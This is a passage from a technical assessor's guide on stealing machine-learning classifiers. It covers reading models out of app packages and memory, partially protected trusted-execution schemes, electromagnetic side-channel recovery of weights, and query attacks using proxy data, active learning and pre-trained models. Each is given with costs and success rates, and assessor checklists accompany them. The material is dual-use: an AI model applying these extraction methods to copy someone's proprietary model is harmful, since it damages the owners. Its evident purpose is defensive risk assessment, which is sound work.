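The newest count, by Nayan and colleagues, covers packages from 2020 to 2023. They could read 48.81% of all the models they found, and the share rose over the four years. After they removed duplicates, about 3,000 different models remained, of which 33.83% were readable. These figures imply that each readable model appeared about eight times on average and each protected one about four times. Many of the readable files are probably public models that developers downloaded for free, so attackers have no need to steal them. The surveys therefore measure how often developers skip protection, not how many valuable models are exposed. The 2026 review, whose search ran to December 2025, includes no later count.

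There is much less evidence for iPhones. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (Hu, 2023) found no earlier research on the subject and attributed this to the difficulty of obtaining and analysing iOS app files. That difficulty also hinders thieves, and Apple lets developers encrypt their models. But an app usually does the same things on iOS and Android, and Hu expects it to have similar weaknesses on both. If the Android version contains the same classifier in a readable file, an attacker can copy it from there even if the iPhone version is encrypted.

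### Reading the model from memory

An attacker can still copy an encrypted model from memory, because the app has to decrypt the model before running it. Cryptographic methods that compute on encrypted data would avoid this, but Nayan and colleagues judge them far too slow for real applications.

Sun and colleagues used deliberately simple methods to try to copy models from 82 apps, nearly all of which encrypted their models. In 53 apps they never got the classifier to run, in many cases because the app required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered models from 18 of the other 29 apps, or 62% (the paper says 66%), and failed on the remaining 11 because of limits in their methods. The success rate across all 82 apps was 22%, but a local attacker would have the required phone number and bank account.

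Of the 15 recovered models the paper describes in detail, 12 stayed in memory longer than necessary and were still readable when the app released that memory to the system. Overwriting the model before releasing the memory would prevent this, but the model has to stay readable while the classifier runs.

One loan app encrypted each model, bundled the encrypted files and encrypted the bundle again. The researchers still recovered the models, because the app had to remove both layers itself. The developer of a malware detector left the model unencrypted but encrypted the description of its inputs, hoping nobody could use the model without it. The researchers read that description from memory too.

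The 18 recovered models appeared in 347 apps because suppliers sell the same model to many customers. An attacker can therefore take a supplier's model from whichever app protects it least. Sun and colleagues also found 60 cases of different companies using the same licence, including one licence that 12 companies used. They contacted 12 vendors about leaked models. Five replied, and two of those said they had no practical way to protect a model.

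When Nayan and colleagues tried the same extraction tool on ten encrypted models from newer apps, they recovered no complete model. This is weak evidence that protection has improved. The same login checks stopped some attempts, and other apps resisted inspection. The tool also identifies models by markers specific to a few frameworks, and developers have since moved to others. A thief interested in one particular app would adapt the method to it.

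An attacker can also run the model using the app's own code, which handles the file format and encryption, so the attacker doesn't have to understand either. In *DeMistify*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) built a tool that locates the model in an app, identifies the smallest part of the app's code needed to run it, and runs that part with inputs the attacker chooses. According to the review, this worked for 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.73%), and the tool could also bypass restrictions such as licence checks.

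Hiding the file at least slows down an attacker who can't read memory. *SODA* (Atrey, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) compared an open model with a hidden one by sending each random queries and counting the classes they revealed. With the hidden model, 1,000 of the app's inputs didn't matter, and the attacker didn't know which ones. For a neural network, the search took 0.09 seconds with the open model and 18.4 seconds with the hidden one, about 200 times as long. That delay is hardly an obstacle on a device where the attacker can send unlimited queries.

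### Putting the model in a protected area

A trusted execution environment prevents an attacker from copying the model out of memory. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues call this a robust solution but note practical challenges. The protected area runs neural networks slowly and has little memory, so large models may not fit. It also lacks easy access to the graphics processor, which 54% of the apps with models in the survey by Sun and colleagues relied on for speed. Researchers have designed protected areas that include the graphics processor, but one of the first, Graviton, requires changes to the hardware.

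Developers therefore often protect only some layers. The 2026 review lists 15 schemes for dividing a model in this way or cutting it into pieces that fit. If the developer protects only the last few layers, anyone who controls the device can copy the early layers exactly. They can then keep those layers fixed and train replacements for the hidden ones, an attack the review calls "freeze-and-retrain". This should take far less data than training a whole substitute model, because the copied layers already turn raw inputs into useful features. The values that pass from the exposed layers to the protected ones also help the attacker, much as intercepted features did in split inference.

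Developers often adapt a public network to their own task. A thief who recognises that network from the exposed layers can use the public versions of the hidden layers as a starting point for recovering them, so hiding a few adapted layers may protect very little.

Some newer schemes try to make the exposed part useless on its own. In TEESlice, the developer leaves a public model outside and puts all the privately trained weights inside, so the exposed part contains nothing secret. In TBNet, two versions of the network work together, and the developer removes connections from the exposed one until it is of little use to a thief. ShadowNet runs the linear layers on the graphics processor with disguised weights. In simplified form, if *W* is the weight matrix of a layer and *A* is a secret matrix, the graphics processor stores only the product *AW*, and the protected area undoes the disguise:

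$$A^{-1}\big((AW)\,x\big) = Wx$$

The matrix *A* has to be simple enough for the slow protected area to reverse quickly.

TSQP is a scheme for compressed networks. These networks store each weight as a small integer *q* and recover its approximate value as *s* × *q*, where many weights share the scale *s*. The developer hides the scales but leaves the integers exposed. An attacker who reads the integers can still learn the relative sizes of all the weights that share a scale, though not their true values. TSQP therefore also changes the parameters to make the exposed integers less informative.

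These protections slow the model down and take work to set up. *SoK* calls the slowdown from trusted execution environments significant and gives it as a reason few developers use them. To try ShadowNet, Nayan and colleagues had to choose a disguise, split the model by a set of rules, generate separate weights for the protected part and write two programs to run the halves. They reproduced the published results but could not test ShadowNet on the models they had collected from apps.

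A model that runs wholly inside the protected area still has to return its answers to the app, so query attacks remain possible. The hardware also still gives off physical signals. A watermark can help the owner prove a theft later, but it doesn't prevent copying.

### What physical traces reveal

Every operation on a chip takes time and draws current, and the changing current creates a magnetic field. Different layers of a neural network do different amounts and kinds of work, so someone who records the timing, power use or magnetic field can often tell where one layer ends and the next begins.

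Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, reconstructed the layers of neural networks using a $3 magnetic sensor. They placed it within a few millimetres of a graphics processor's power cable and recorded the signal while the processor handled one batch of inputs. The signal drops sharply between steps because the processor has to wait until all its parts have finished. The researchers had trained a neural network on recordings from their own hardware to recognise each kind of step, such as a convolution or a ReLU. They then estimated the size of each layer and corrected the estimates so that each layer's output fitted the next layer's input. The method could reconstruct networks as deep as ResNet101, which has about a hundred layers.

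This signal depended on the kind of operation and hardly on the numbers involved, so it revealed the architecture but not the weights. The architecture is still useful to a thief planning a query attack. The review reports an attack in which timing measurements from a shared cache made model extraction up to 5.8 times more effective. Most of the benefit came from learning the model's input image size.

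To recover weights, an attacker needs a signal that changes with the numbers themselves. A layer multiplies inputs *x* by weights *w* and adds up the products one at a time:

$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j$$

The chip stores each partial sum *s*<sub>*j*</sub> as a row of ones and zeros, and the strength of its electromagnetic emission depends slightly on how many of those bits are ones, or on how many change when a new sum replaces the old one. The attacker knows the inputs, so for every possible value of *w*<sub>1</sub>, they can calculate the first sum for each recorded input and predict the strength of the emission. The predictions from the correct value rise and fall with the measurements, and those from wrong values generally match less closely. Once *w*<sub>1</sub> is known, the attacker can calculate the first sum and move on to *w*<sub>2</sub>.

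The method is feasible because it tests the weights one at a time. A small filter with nine 8-bit weights has 256<sup>9</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, possible settings, but the attacker needs to test only 9 × 256 = 2,304 values. Each test needs many recordings because the effect of a single weight is tiny compared with the noise from the rest of the chip.

CSI NN, which Batina and colleagues published in 2019, was an early success with this approach. They used timing and electromagnetic emissions to recover the architecture and weights of small networks on microcontrollers, the simple processors in many IoT devices. The microcontrollers ran at 20 and 84 MHz and performed one operation at a time, which made the signals fairly easy to separate.

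### How long the attack takes on an edge GPU

Graphics processors are harder targets because they run many operations at once. Until recently, attacks using physical traces had recovered only a model's architecture from them. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) was the first to recover weights. The attack was shown on two Nvidia computers for edge devices, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, both running a version of the image classifier EfficientNet.

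The attacker needs physical access to the device. The team removed the heatsink, cooled the chip with an external fan and held a small probe near the capacitors next to the chip. An oscilloscope recorded the signal at 10 billion samples per second. They also needed a second, identical device on which they could set the weights themselves, to learn when and how each weight affected the signal. The attacker must already know the model's architecture, though methods like that of Maia and colleagues can recover it.

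On the Jetson Nano, recording took 10 days and lining up the recordings took another one or two. After that, each 16-bit weight took about six minutes to compute, and some needed up to 20 million recordings. The team recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers, which amounts to about 40 days of computing on one machine, although many machines can share the work. On the Orin Nano, recording and alignment each took a day, and each 8-bit weight took five minutes to compute, but the team recovered only 316 parameters, all from the first layer. In deeper layers, this chip adds four products at once, so the attacker has to guess four weights together, from about 4 billion combinations. Feeding the network inputs that make three of the four products zero would avoid this, but nobody has yet shown that it works for deep layers in practice.

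These recovered parameters are far from a full copy of the model, because EfficientNet has millions. Extracting a million at six minutes each would take one machine more than 11 years, or a hundred machines about six weeks. Horvath and colleagues consider a full extraction beyond their own means but within reach of a well-funded company or state. The layers they reached are also the least valuable, since the early layers of an image classifier mostly detect simple features such as edges, and a thief can get layers that do this from a public model.

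Sun and colleagues estimate that developing a face-recognition model costs about $770,000, nearly all of it engineers' salaries, and they cite licence fees of $50,000 to $200,000 a year. A thief who could buy a licence would be unlikely to spend months in a laboratory instead. The risk is more serious for a model that nobody sells, or one that protects something much more valuable than the model. Even then, a thief who had the device would first check whether its storage contains the model in readable form.

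### Defending accelerators and microcontrollers

Nvidia responded to the attack by recommending that users prevent physical access, which a manufacturer can't do after selling the device. Horvath and colleagues list some technical defences. Shielding weakens the signal. Shuffling the order of the multiplications makes it hard to tell which weight produced which part of a recording. Masking mixes the numbers with random values so that the signal no longer correlates with the original numbers, but it slows the classifier down.

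Many of these defences require changes to the chip or its software, which owners of finished products can't make. The 2026 version of *No TPU Left Behind*, by Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, presents one that needs neither. It protects models on Google's Edge TPU, a small chip that runs a fixed set of neural-network operations. The developer trains several versions of each layer, each compatible with every version of the other layers, and the device picks one version of each layer at random for every prediction. With *V* versions of *L* layers, there are *V*<sup>*L*</sup> possible networks. A penalty for similarity during training keeps the versions different.

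The team measured leakage by comparing recordings made with one fixed input to recordings made with random inputs:

$$t = \frac{\mu_f - \mu_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_f^2/N_f + \sigma_r^2/N_r}}$$

Here *μ* is the average signal, *σ*² its variance and *N* the number of recordings, for the fixed (*f*) and random (*r*) inputs. By convention, a score above 4.5 indicates a leak. Switching between versions adds variance, which increases the denominator and lowers the score.

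In a small digit classifier with two versions per layer, the second layer's score fell from 312 to 101, but the first layer's fell only from 155 to 152 because its signal depends mostly on the input. In an EfficientNet variant, protecting the two layers that Horvath and colleagues had attacked with three versions of each lowered their scores by 71.4% and 48.8%, while accuracy dropped only from 87.4% to 87.1%. However, the average prediction took 62 milliseconds instead of 19.5, because the chip has to compute all three versions, including the convolutions it doesn't need.

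In their strongest configuration, with eight very different versions, most of the second layer's signal in the digit classifier fell below 4.5, while the first layer still reached 42. That test used 20,000 recordings, compared with 100,000 in the earlier one. For the same leak, the score grows with the square root of the number of recordings, so an attacker with 2 million would get a score ten times as high. Horvath and colleagues needed up to 20 million for some weights. A score below 4.5 after 20,000 recordings is therefore weak evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who collects millions. The experiments also measured only leakage and did not test whether anyone could still recover the weights. The defence probably makes an attack harder, but it is not known how much harder.

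Microcontrollers have even fewer options. A 2024 survey by Huckelberry and colleagues, which the 2026 review summarises, concluded that masking, obfuscation and even ordinary encrypted connections demand too much computation for them. They can still use protection built into the chip, such as a secure start-up process and settings that block access to its memory. These can keep someone from reading the file, but they do nothing about electromagnetic emissions. The devices that CSI NN showed to be vulnerable in 2019 are therefore also the hardest to protect, although the small models they run are often cheap to replace.

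### A checklist for the assessor

1. **Unpack every released version of the product** and look for the model, on all platforms and in old versions that are still available. Don't rely on file names, because Sun and colleagues found that 24 of 100 apps followed no clear naming convention. If the model is readable, deal with that before spending money on tests of query attacks.
2. **Check models that the app downloads after installation.** The same survey found 109 apps with machine-learning software but no model in the package.
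3. **Find the decryption key.** If it is in the package, treat the file as readable.
4. **Run the app on a phone under your full control** and check whether the decrypted model appears in memory, and for how long. Use an account that can reach the classifier, since a failed login proves nothing about protection.
5. **List everyone else who ships the same model**, including customers and suppliers, and put their copies through the same checks.
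6. **If the model runs in a protected area, find out which layers stay outside.** Compare them with public models, then train replacements for the hidden layers and measure the accuracy and fidelity of the result.
7. **Ask whether a thief could keep the device for several weeks.** If so, compare the cost of a laboratory attack with the cost of a licence or a new model, and check which memory locks the chip offers and whether they are switched on.

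If none of these checks produces a copy of the model, an attacker has to reconstruct it from its behaviour. The risk then depends on which inputs they can collect and what answers they receive.

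## Estimating how far an attacker gets with collected data

An attacker who can only query a classifier has to find inputs to send it. The quality of the copy depends heavily on how closely those inputs resemble the victim classifier's training data, so an assessor should find out what similar data exist outside the company.

### What data an attacker may hold

*I Stolenly Swear* (Oliynyk et al.) compares 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and sorts the real data used in them into three grades. Original data, also called in-distribution data, are the same kind of input as the victim's training data and come from the same sources. Problem-domain data suit the same task but come from other sources. Non-problem-domain data are unrelated to the task. The two weaker grades are commonly called proxy data.

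Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on its own photographs of moles. More photographs from the same clinics are in-distribution data, mole photographs from another country are problem-domain data, and holiday snapshots are unrelated data. An attacker can expect the best copy of the classifier from in-distribution data and usually the worst from unrelated data.

The grades are not clearly separated in practice. In most experiments, the attacker's original data are a random part of the victim's own training set, which few real outsiders could obtain. Collections treated as unrelated often overlap with the victim's task. Researchers usually take unrelated images from ImageNet, a public set of 1.2 million labelled photographs, but ImageNet includes many dogs and ships, which are also classes in CIFAR-10. Some teams remove the overlapping images, which a real attacker would keep, and others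 only report the overlap.

### Knockoff Nets

Knockoff Nets, which Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz published in 2019, is the standard attack with proxy data. The attacker takes the queries from a large public image collection. The images need not belong to any of the victim model's classes. A bird classifier that receives a picture of a teapot still returns a probability for every species, and those probabilities depend on the colours and shapes it uses to tell birds apart. The attacker can pick images at random or use a program that learns from the victim model's outputs which kinds of image are most useful.

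In *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this attack against five classifiers before adding their own defence. The classifiers returned soft labels, and the attacker knew their architecture. In the table, we assume that the team used the same pairs of image collections as in its detection tests.

| Victim's task | Attacker's images | Victim's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
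|---|---|---|---|
| **Handwritten digits** | Clothing | 99.21% | 97.23% |
| **Clothing** | Handwritten digits | 86.08% | 48.67% |
| **CIFAR-10 (10 classes)** | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 94.27% | 87.11% |
| **CIFAR-100** | CIFAR-10 | 74.53% | 49.31% |
| **17 kinds of flower** | Indoor scenes | 88.82% | 82.35% |

Pictures of clothing were enough to copy a digit classifier, but pictures of digits worked poorly for copying a clothing classifier. Between the two CIFAR collections, too, copying worked better in one direction than the other. Variety seems to matter more than subject, since more varied images test more of what the victim classifier has learned. An owner therefore can't assume that a flower classifier is safe because the attacker has no pictures of flowers.

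### Choosing queries by active learning

Attackers with a small query budget try to make each query count. Many use active learning, a method that researchers developed to save on human labelling:

1. The attacker queries the victim classifier with a small random sample and trains a first substitute model on the answers.
2. The substitute predicts the class of every input left in the attacker's pool. This uses no queries.
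3. The attacker ranks the inputs by how uncertain the substitute is about them. A common measure is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when all classes look equally likely.
4. The attacker queries the victim with the most uncertain inputs, adds the answers to the training set, retrains the substitute, and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

Another rule, called k-centre, picks inputs that differ as much as possible from those already queried, so that the attacker doesn't pay for near-duplicates.

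Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2018), in *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls*, tried active learning on a real online service that classifies text as subjective or objective. A free account allowed 1,000 calls a day, so collecting labels for 10,000 tweets took ten days' allowance. A substitute trained on half of the tweets disagreed with the service on about 13% of the other half.

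They then started again with 100 training tweets and 100 test tweets, and added training tweets either by active learning or at random. The table gives the higher of the two classes' disagreement rates.

| Training tweets | Active learning | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 33.78% | 33.78% |
| **324** | 28.38% | 31.08% |
| **679** | 24.32% | 30.77% |
| **1,107** | 19.23% | 31.08% |

The percentages imply that the service called 74 of the 100 test tweets subjective and 26 objective. The best substitute trained with active learning therefore agreed with it on 81 tweets, and the one trained on randomly chosen data agreed on 69. A program that always answered "subjective" would have agreed on 74. The comparison favours active learning, but 100 tweets is a very small test set, and the team also used it to tune the substitute. Oddly, agreement also did not improve when the randomly chosen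 data more than tripled.

Including the test tweets, the largest of these attacks needed 1,207 calls, or two days' allowance. A daily limit mostly delays an attacker. At 1,000 calls a day, an attack of 45,000 queries takes 45 days from one account, and less if the attacker opens several. The delay helps if someone checks the logs during those weeks. *I Stolenly Swear* cites a survey in which most deployed models accepted no outside queries. Unlimited access was the second most common answer, and some models allowed fewer than 100 or fewer than 1,000 queries. Most laboratory attacks use between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, so an owner should judge their results against the limit the product enforces.

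### Whether clever queries help

Active learning gives mixed results when the attacker's pool consists of proxy images. Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, in *Army of Thieves*, suspect that a single substitute selects images poorly in the early rounds, when it has been trained on too little data to identify the informative ones. They replaced it with an ensemble of five networks of different designs. Their attacker could draw from all of ImageNet, make up to 30,000 queries, and see only hard labels.

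The attacker set aside 3,000 queries for validation and used the rest in ten rounds of 2,700. After each round, all five networks in the ensemble classified the remaining images, and the attacker queried the ones where they disagreed most or where their average prediction had the highest entropy. In some versions, the attacker also added images without querying the victim. If all five networks agreed on an image's label with at least 90% confidence, the attacker used that label. The table gives accuracy.

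| Victim's task | Victim | One network, random queries | One network, entropy | Ensemble, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | 92.18% | 75.64% | 74.21% | 83.06% |
| **CIFAR-100** | 61.38% | 43.00% | 40.59% | 50.09% |
| **Objects (Caltech-256)** | 78.43% | 59.01% | 54.14% | 68.21% |
| **Birds (CUBS-200)** | 77.11% | 33.78% | 29.43% | 45.85% |

Choosing queries by entropy with one network was worse than choosing at random on all four tasks. The five-network ensemble beat random choice by 7 to 12 percentage points, but little of that gain came from better queries. The ensemble included a ResNet-34, the same architecture used for the single-network results. Trained on the ensemble's queries, the ResNet-34 reached 74.21%, 43.77%, 59.37% and 36.29%, between 1.4 points worse and 2.5 points better than random choice. Most of the gain must have come from the other four networks and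 from combining the networks' votes. On CIFAR-10, an EfficientNet in the ensemble reached 87.61%, more than the ensemble as a whole.

Only 54.81% of the adversarial examples made with that EfficientNet fooled the victim, compared with 97.64% of those made with the ResNet-34, which shared the victim's architecture. An attacker who wants adversarial examples may gain more from knowing the victim's architecture than from having the most accurate copy.

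Query choice mattered much more in an older attack on three commercial cloud services. In *CloudLeak*, Yu, Yang and colleagues gave their attacker images from the victim's own domain, such as traffic signs for a traffic-sign classifier, and a network that someone else had trained on a large public collection. The attacker altered each image slightly so that the substitute was close to changing its classification, then queried the victim with it. The answer for an image near the boundary between two classes gives more information about where that boundary lies than the answer for an obvious case.

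The best copies came within two points of each of the four victims' accuracy with 1,500 to 2,550 queries, which cost $1.00 to $7.65. Copies trained on unaltered random images from the same domain were 6 to 16 points worse. Query strategy can therefore make a large difference when the attacker already has suitable images and can afford only a few thousand queries.

### Separating the data from the strategy

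*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that research on model stealing often attributes success to the attack method when it came from the attacker's data. The paper describes attackers by the in-distribution data they hold, the other data they hold, and the rule they use to choose queries. Published attacks differ in all three, so comparing two attacks rarely shows which factor caused the difference in results.

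Data from outside the distribution might be useless to an attacker, depending on how the classifier behaves there. For example, a classifier might divide a plane into two classes along the line $y = \alpha x$. Real inputs have *x* between 20 and 80, so its behavior outside that range doesn't matter to anyone using it. If the same line continues outside the range, an attacker can learn $\alpha$ from queries anywhere, and two points are enough.

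Now suppose that the boundary follows a different line in each outer region. Each new line has its own slope and intercept, so with *k* extra lines the attacker has to estimate

$$1 + 2k$$

parameters. One extra line on each side makes five parameters and requires at least six points. Two on each side make nine parameters and require at least ten points. The part between 20 and 80 has not changed, but an attacker who doesn't know where it begins and ends has to map everything. Someone who knows the real range can ignore the outer regions and still needs only two points.

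To test this on real classifiers, Shafran and colleagues built an altered victim that gives misleading answers outside the distribution. If the original classifier's confidence on a query is above a chosen threshold, the altered victim returns the true prediction. Otherwise, it finds the reference point nearest the query, out of five for each class, and returns plausible probabilities for the wrong class assigned to that point. Similar queries usually get the same false class, so the attacker can't spot the deception by looking for inconsistent answers.

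### What in-distribution data achieve

The baseline attacker in these experiments has a random subset of the victim's training inputs, queries the victim only with those, and receives soft labels. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and MNLI, a language task in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Attacker's share of the training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on MNLI |
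|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| **50%** | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| **Victim classifier** | 95.54% | 83.64% |

With a tenth of the data, the copy was 16 points worse than the victim on images but only 6 points worse on text. Just 5% of the data was enough to extract victims that classified house numbers or the sentiment of film reviews. The victim's size made almost no difference in a test with three CIFAR-10 networks of similar accuracy.

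The researchers then let the attacker query with other data as well, until the total number of queries equalled the size of the training set. This greatly helped attackers with few real inputs. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 images (500) and photographs of house numbers for the remaining queries, the substitute reached 75.33%. An attacker with half the training data gained at most 1.4% from any extra source.

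Adding about 49,500 pictures of house numbers to 500 real images gave slightly worse results than using 5,000 real images alone. Roughly speaking, one in-distribution query was worth more than ten unrelated ones in this case. By comparison, the active-learning studies that Shafran and colleagues cite report improvements on CIFAR-10 of up to 7% when 5% of the data are labeled, and up to 5% when 10% are.

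In-distribution data matter more than the query strategy because a strategy can only choose among the inputs an attacker has. If none of those inputs resembles the real ones, a strategy that picks the most uncertain input may pick one that is uncertain only because it is strange. The attacker also can't tell from the classifier's answers which queries improved the substitute on the real task.

The test with the altered victim confirmed that proxy data help an attacker only if the victim returns useful answers to them. As the threshold rose, the performance of attackers who relied on extra queries fell to the baseline attacker's level or below. Against the language classifier, Wikipedia sentences and nonsense text made of real words remained more effective, unlike random letters, because they share most of their vocabulary with the real inputs. Text classifiers may therefore be easier to copy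 with proxy data than image classifiers.

This experiment has a weakness, because the altered victim also gives false answers to honest users. At a confidence threshold of 75%, it gave false answers to 7.4% of real CIFAR-10 test images, and its accuracy fell to 91.4%. At 95%, the figures were 40.5% and 60.4%. Thresholds low enough to keep the victim useful barely affected the attacker, and a failure to copy a victim that is wrong 40% of the time proves little. The team presents the altered victim as a way to test its hypothesis and does not recommend it as a defence. An ordinary classifier is not altered to give false answers, and its answers to proxy images are often informative.

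The paper also estimates that a random image has a 0.00001% chance of falling within the distribution of the CIFAR-10 classifier, but this figure depends heavily on the softmax temperature. An image counts as inside the distribution if the classifier is at least 90% confident about it. The researchers got 0.00001% after raising the temperature to 2, which lowers confidence. At the normal temperature, 59% of random images passed the same test. The test measures confidence, which is a poor guide to whether an image is realistic.

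They also argue that an attacker who could reliably recognise in-distribution inputs and had labels for them could already classify them, and so would have no reason to steal the model. But attackers seldom need to recognise these inputs reliably. Anyone who knows that a service sorts animal photographs can guess that a photograph of a cat is a sensible query.

### How far proxy data can replace the original

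*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) makes the fairest comparison between original and problem-domain data, because it keeps the number of queries equal. The victims were three CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned hard labels. The problem-domain data came from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but consists largely of ImageNet photographs. The table gives the substitute's fidelity for one victim, whose accuracy was 93.61%.

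| Queries | Original data | Problem-domain data | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000** | 82.50% | 71.49% | 11.0 |
| **5,000** | 88.54% | 82.24% | 6.3 |
| **10,000** | 91.01% | 84.69% | 6.3 |
| **20,000** | 92.40% | 87.52% | 4.9 |
| **45,000** | 93.40% | 89.64% | 3.8 |

The original data produced more faithful copies at every budget, as Shafran and colleagues would predict, but an attacker could make up most of the difference with more queries. Judging by the neighbouring rows, the copy trained on 45,000 problem-domain images was about as faithful as one trained on 7,000 originals would be. Across the three victims, the attacker needed roughly five to eight times as many problem-domain images as originals to reach the fidelity that 45,000 problem-domain images gave. At the cloud price of $1.50 per 1,000 requests, 45,000 queries cost $67.50, so a shortage of original data would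 not have protected these classifiers from anyone who could send that many.

The attacker in this experiment would have underestimated the copy's fidelity. It was 77.88% on held-out images from CINIC-10, which are harder to classify than those in CIFAR-10, but 89.64% on the victim's own test set. An owner who tests a substitute on public images can make the same mistake and conclude that the product is safer than it is.

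Mei and colleagues compared a few in-distribution images with the same images plus a large number of proxy images:

| Victim's task | In-distribution images | Accuracy with these alone | Accuracy with proxy images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | 500 | 35.77% | 87.09% |
| **CIFAR-10** | 5,000 | 70.77% | 89.27% |
| **CIFAR-100** | 500 | 8.19% | 51.83% |
| **CIFAR-100** | 5,000 | 36.59% | 61.71% |
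| **17 kinds of flower** | 100 | 28.82% | 81.76% |

The proxy images account for the whole result in the first row, since the Knockoff Nets attack reached 87.11% on the same victim with no in-distribution images. This is consistent with the finding that an in-distribution query is worth more, because the combined attacks used many more queries. It also shows that a victim can be exposed even when outsiders have almost none of its data. However, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are similar because their creators took both from the same collection of small web images, and an attacker may have no dataset that close to a specialised product's data.

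### What a pre-trained model adds

Shafran and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't reduce both the data and the queries they need unless the other data happen to be informative. The attacker may also start with knowledge that came from neither, by using a pre-trained model, which is a network that someone has already trained on a large, general collection of data. Many are free to download, and the largest and most versatile are called foundation models. A developer adapts one to a new task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. An attacker can fine-tune one on the victim's answers.

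Experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest how much pre-training helps an attacker. Oliynyk and colleagues started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet and reached about 82% accuracy with 1,000 original images and hard labels. The baseline attacker in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* reached 79.21% with 5,000 images and soft labels. The two teams used different networks, but pre-training is probably the main reason for the difference.

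Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, studied victims built on public models. Their attacker sent 5,000 random ImageNet photographs, received hard labels, and used them to fine-tune a large vision transformer, a type of foundation model for images. Fidelity reached 94.28% when the CIFAR-10 victim was built on the same transformer, and 73.20% when it was built on a ResNet-18, a much smaller network.

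The researchers explain the difference by how the owner made these victims. The owner kept the public network fixed and trained only a new last layer, a common shortcut known as linear probing. Leaving out the final conversion to probabilities, the victim is then

$$f(x) = W\,\phi(x)$$

where $\phi$ is the public network and *W* the private last layer. An attacker who has downloaded the same $\phi$ needs to learn only *W*. For ten classes and this transformer, *W* holds about 10,000 numbers, while the whole network has 303 million.

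The size of the gap is partly an effect of accuracy, because a substitute learns a victim's correct answers much more easily than its mistakes. For one victim, Oliynyk and colleagues found that the copy reproduced 98.44% of the correct predictions but only 21.13% of the wrong ones. If *A* is the victim's accuracy, and *c* and *m* are the shares of correct and wrong predictions that the substitute reproduces, then

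$$\text{Fidelity} = A\,c + (1-A)\,m$$

and with *c* much larger than *m*, a more accurate victim gives higher fidelity. The transformer victim was 97.61% accurate and the ResNet-18 victim only 80.74%. With the values of *c* and *m* above, that difference alone would produce a gap of about 13 points out of the 21. (*Attackers Can Do Better* describes the victim's accuracy as a limit on fidelity, but the formula sets no such limit, and one of the paper's own substitutes slightly exceeds it.)

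When the owner fine-tuned every layer, the gap between ResNets and transformers nearly disappeared on CIFAR-10, with fidelity of 90.9% to 94.0% for the ResNet victims and 91.1% to 94.0% for the two transformers. On a harder task with 67 kinds of indoor scene, the transformers remained easier to copy, with fidelity of 54% to 56% compared with 41% to 49% for the ResNets. On a task with 256 kinds of object, the larger ResNets were about as easy to copy as the transformers.

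Raj and Varma's conclusion that owners must choose between accuracy and protection from theft is too strong for an owner who fears a competitor. The substitute that copied the weak ResNet-18 victim was 82.97% accurate, better than the victim. By selling a weaker product, the owner would have lost customers, and the thief would still have obtained a good classifier.

The public model the attacker uses is the larger concern because the owner has no control over it. Against a victim transformer that classifies indoor scenes, a ResNet-34 substitute reached 25.44% fidelity, while a large transformer trained with the same budget reached 46.79%. None of the query strategies in *Army of Thieves* produced an improvement nearly as large.

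These results show that an attacker without in-distribution images may still have enough data to copy a classifier. The attacker who copied the CIFAR-10 classifiers had no such images and used only a tenth as many queries as the victim had training images. This worked because the substitute had already learned what cats and lorries look like. The attack did much worse on indoor scenes, where the substitute's accuracy stayed below 60% while the best victims exceeded 85%. Prior knowledge still decides the outcome, as Shafran and colleagues argue, but the attacker can download much of it if the task resembles what public models have learned.

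### Questions about the public availability of similar data

- **Did any of the training data come from a public or commercial source?** If so, assume that an attacker can get the same data. Include data that the company cleaned or cropped before training, since the attacker can often start from the same originals.
- **Who else collects such inputs in the ordinary course of business?** A rival hospital or a maker of similar machines may hold better data than any public collection. Customers also keep the inputs they send, and a large customer may have thousands.
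- **Is there a public collection for the same task?** If there is, take the number of original inputs that would give a damaging copy, multiply it by five to eight, and compare the result with the number of queries one customer can send in a month. The multiplier comes from small photographs of everyday objects, so an owner with a different kind of input should measure it again.
- **If only unrelated data are available, how varied are they?** A large mixed collection is a more serious threat than a narrow one. For a text classifier, ordinary sentences on other subjects may be enough.
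- **Do public pre-trained models already handle this kind of input?** Fine-tune the best one on a few hundred labelled examples. If it performs well, an attacker needs little data. If it fails, as it might on vibration recordings, the attacker needs many more realistic inputs.
- **Which public model did the developers start from, and can outsiders find out?** Check the documentation, job advertisements and licence notices. This matters most if the developers trained only the last layer.
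- **Would a thief need every class?** In *I Stolenly Swear*, Oliynyk and colleagues describe an experiment in which copying only some of the classes gave better results for the same number of queries. A competitor who wants to recognise three common faults can ignore the rare ones, for which data are hardest to find.

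## Estimating how far an attacker gets with synthetic data

An attacker who has no suitable inputs can make them. In a data-free attack, the attacker trains the substitute model only on synthetic inputs, usually produced by another neural network called a generator. The attacker has to know the size and format of the victim classifier's inputs but needs no examples of them. This works on image classifiers but takes a very large number of queries, so an owner who relies on keeping the data secret should find out how many queries an outsider can send.

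### How the attack works

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN pairs a generator, which makes synthetic samples, with a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones, and each network trains against the other. In a data-free attack, the substitute model takes the discriminator's place:

1. The attacker feeds random numbers *z* into the generator *G*, which turns them into an input *G*(*z*), such as an image.
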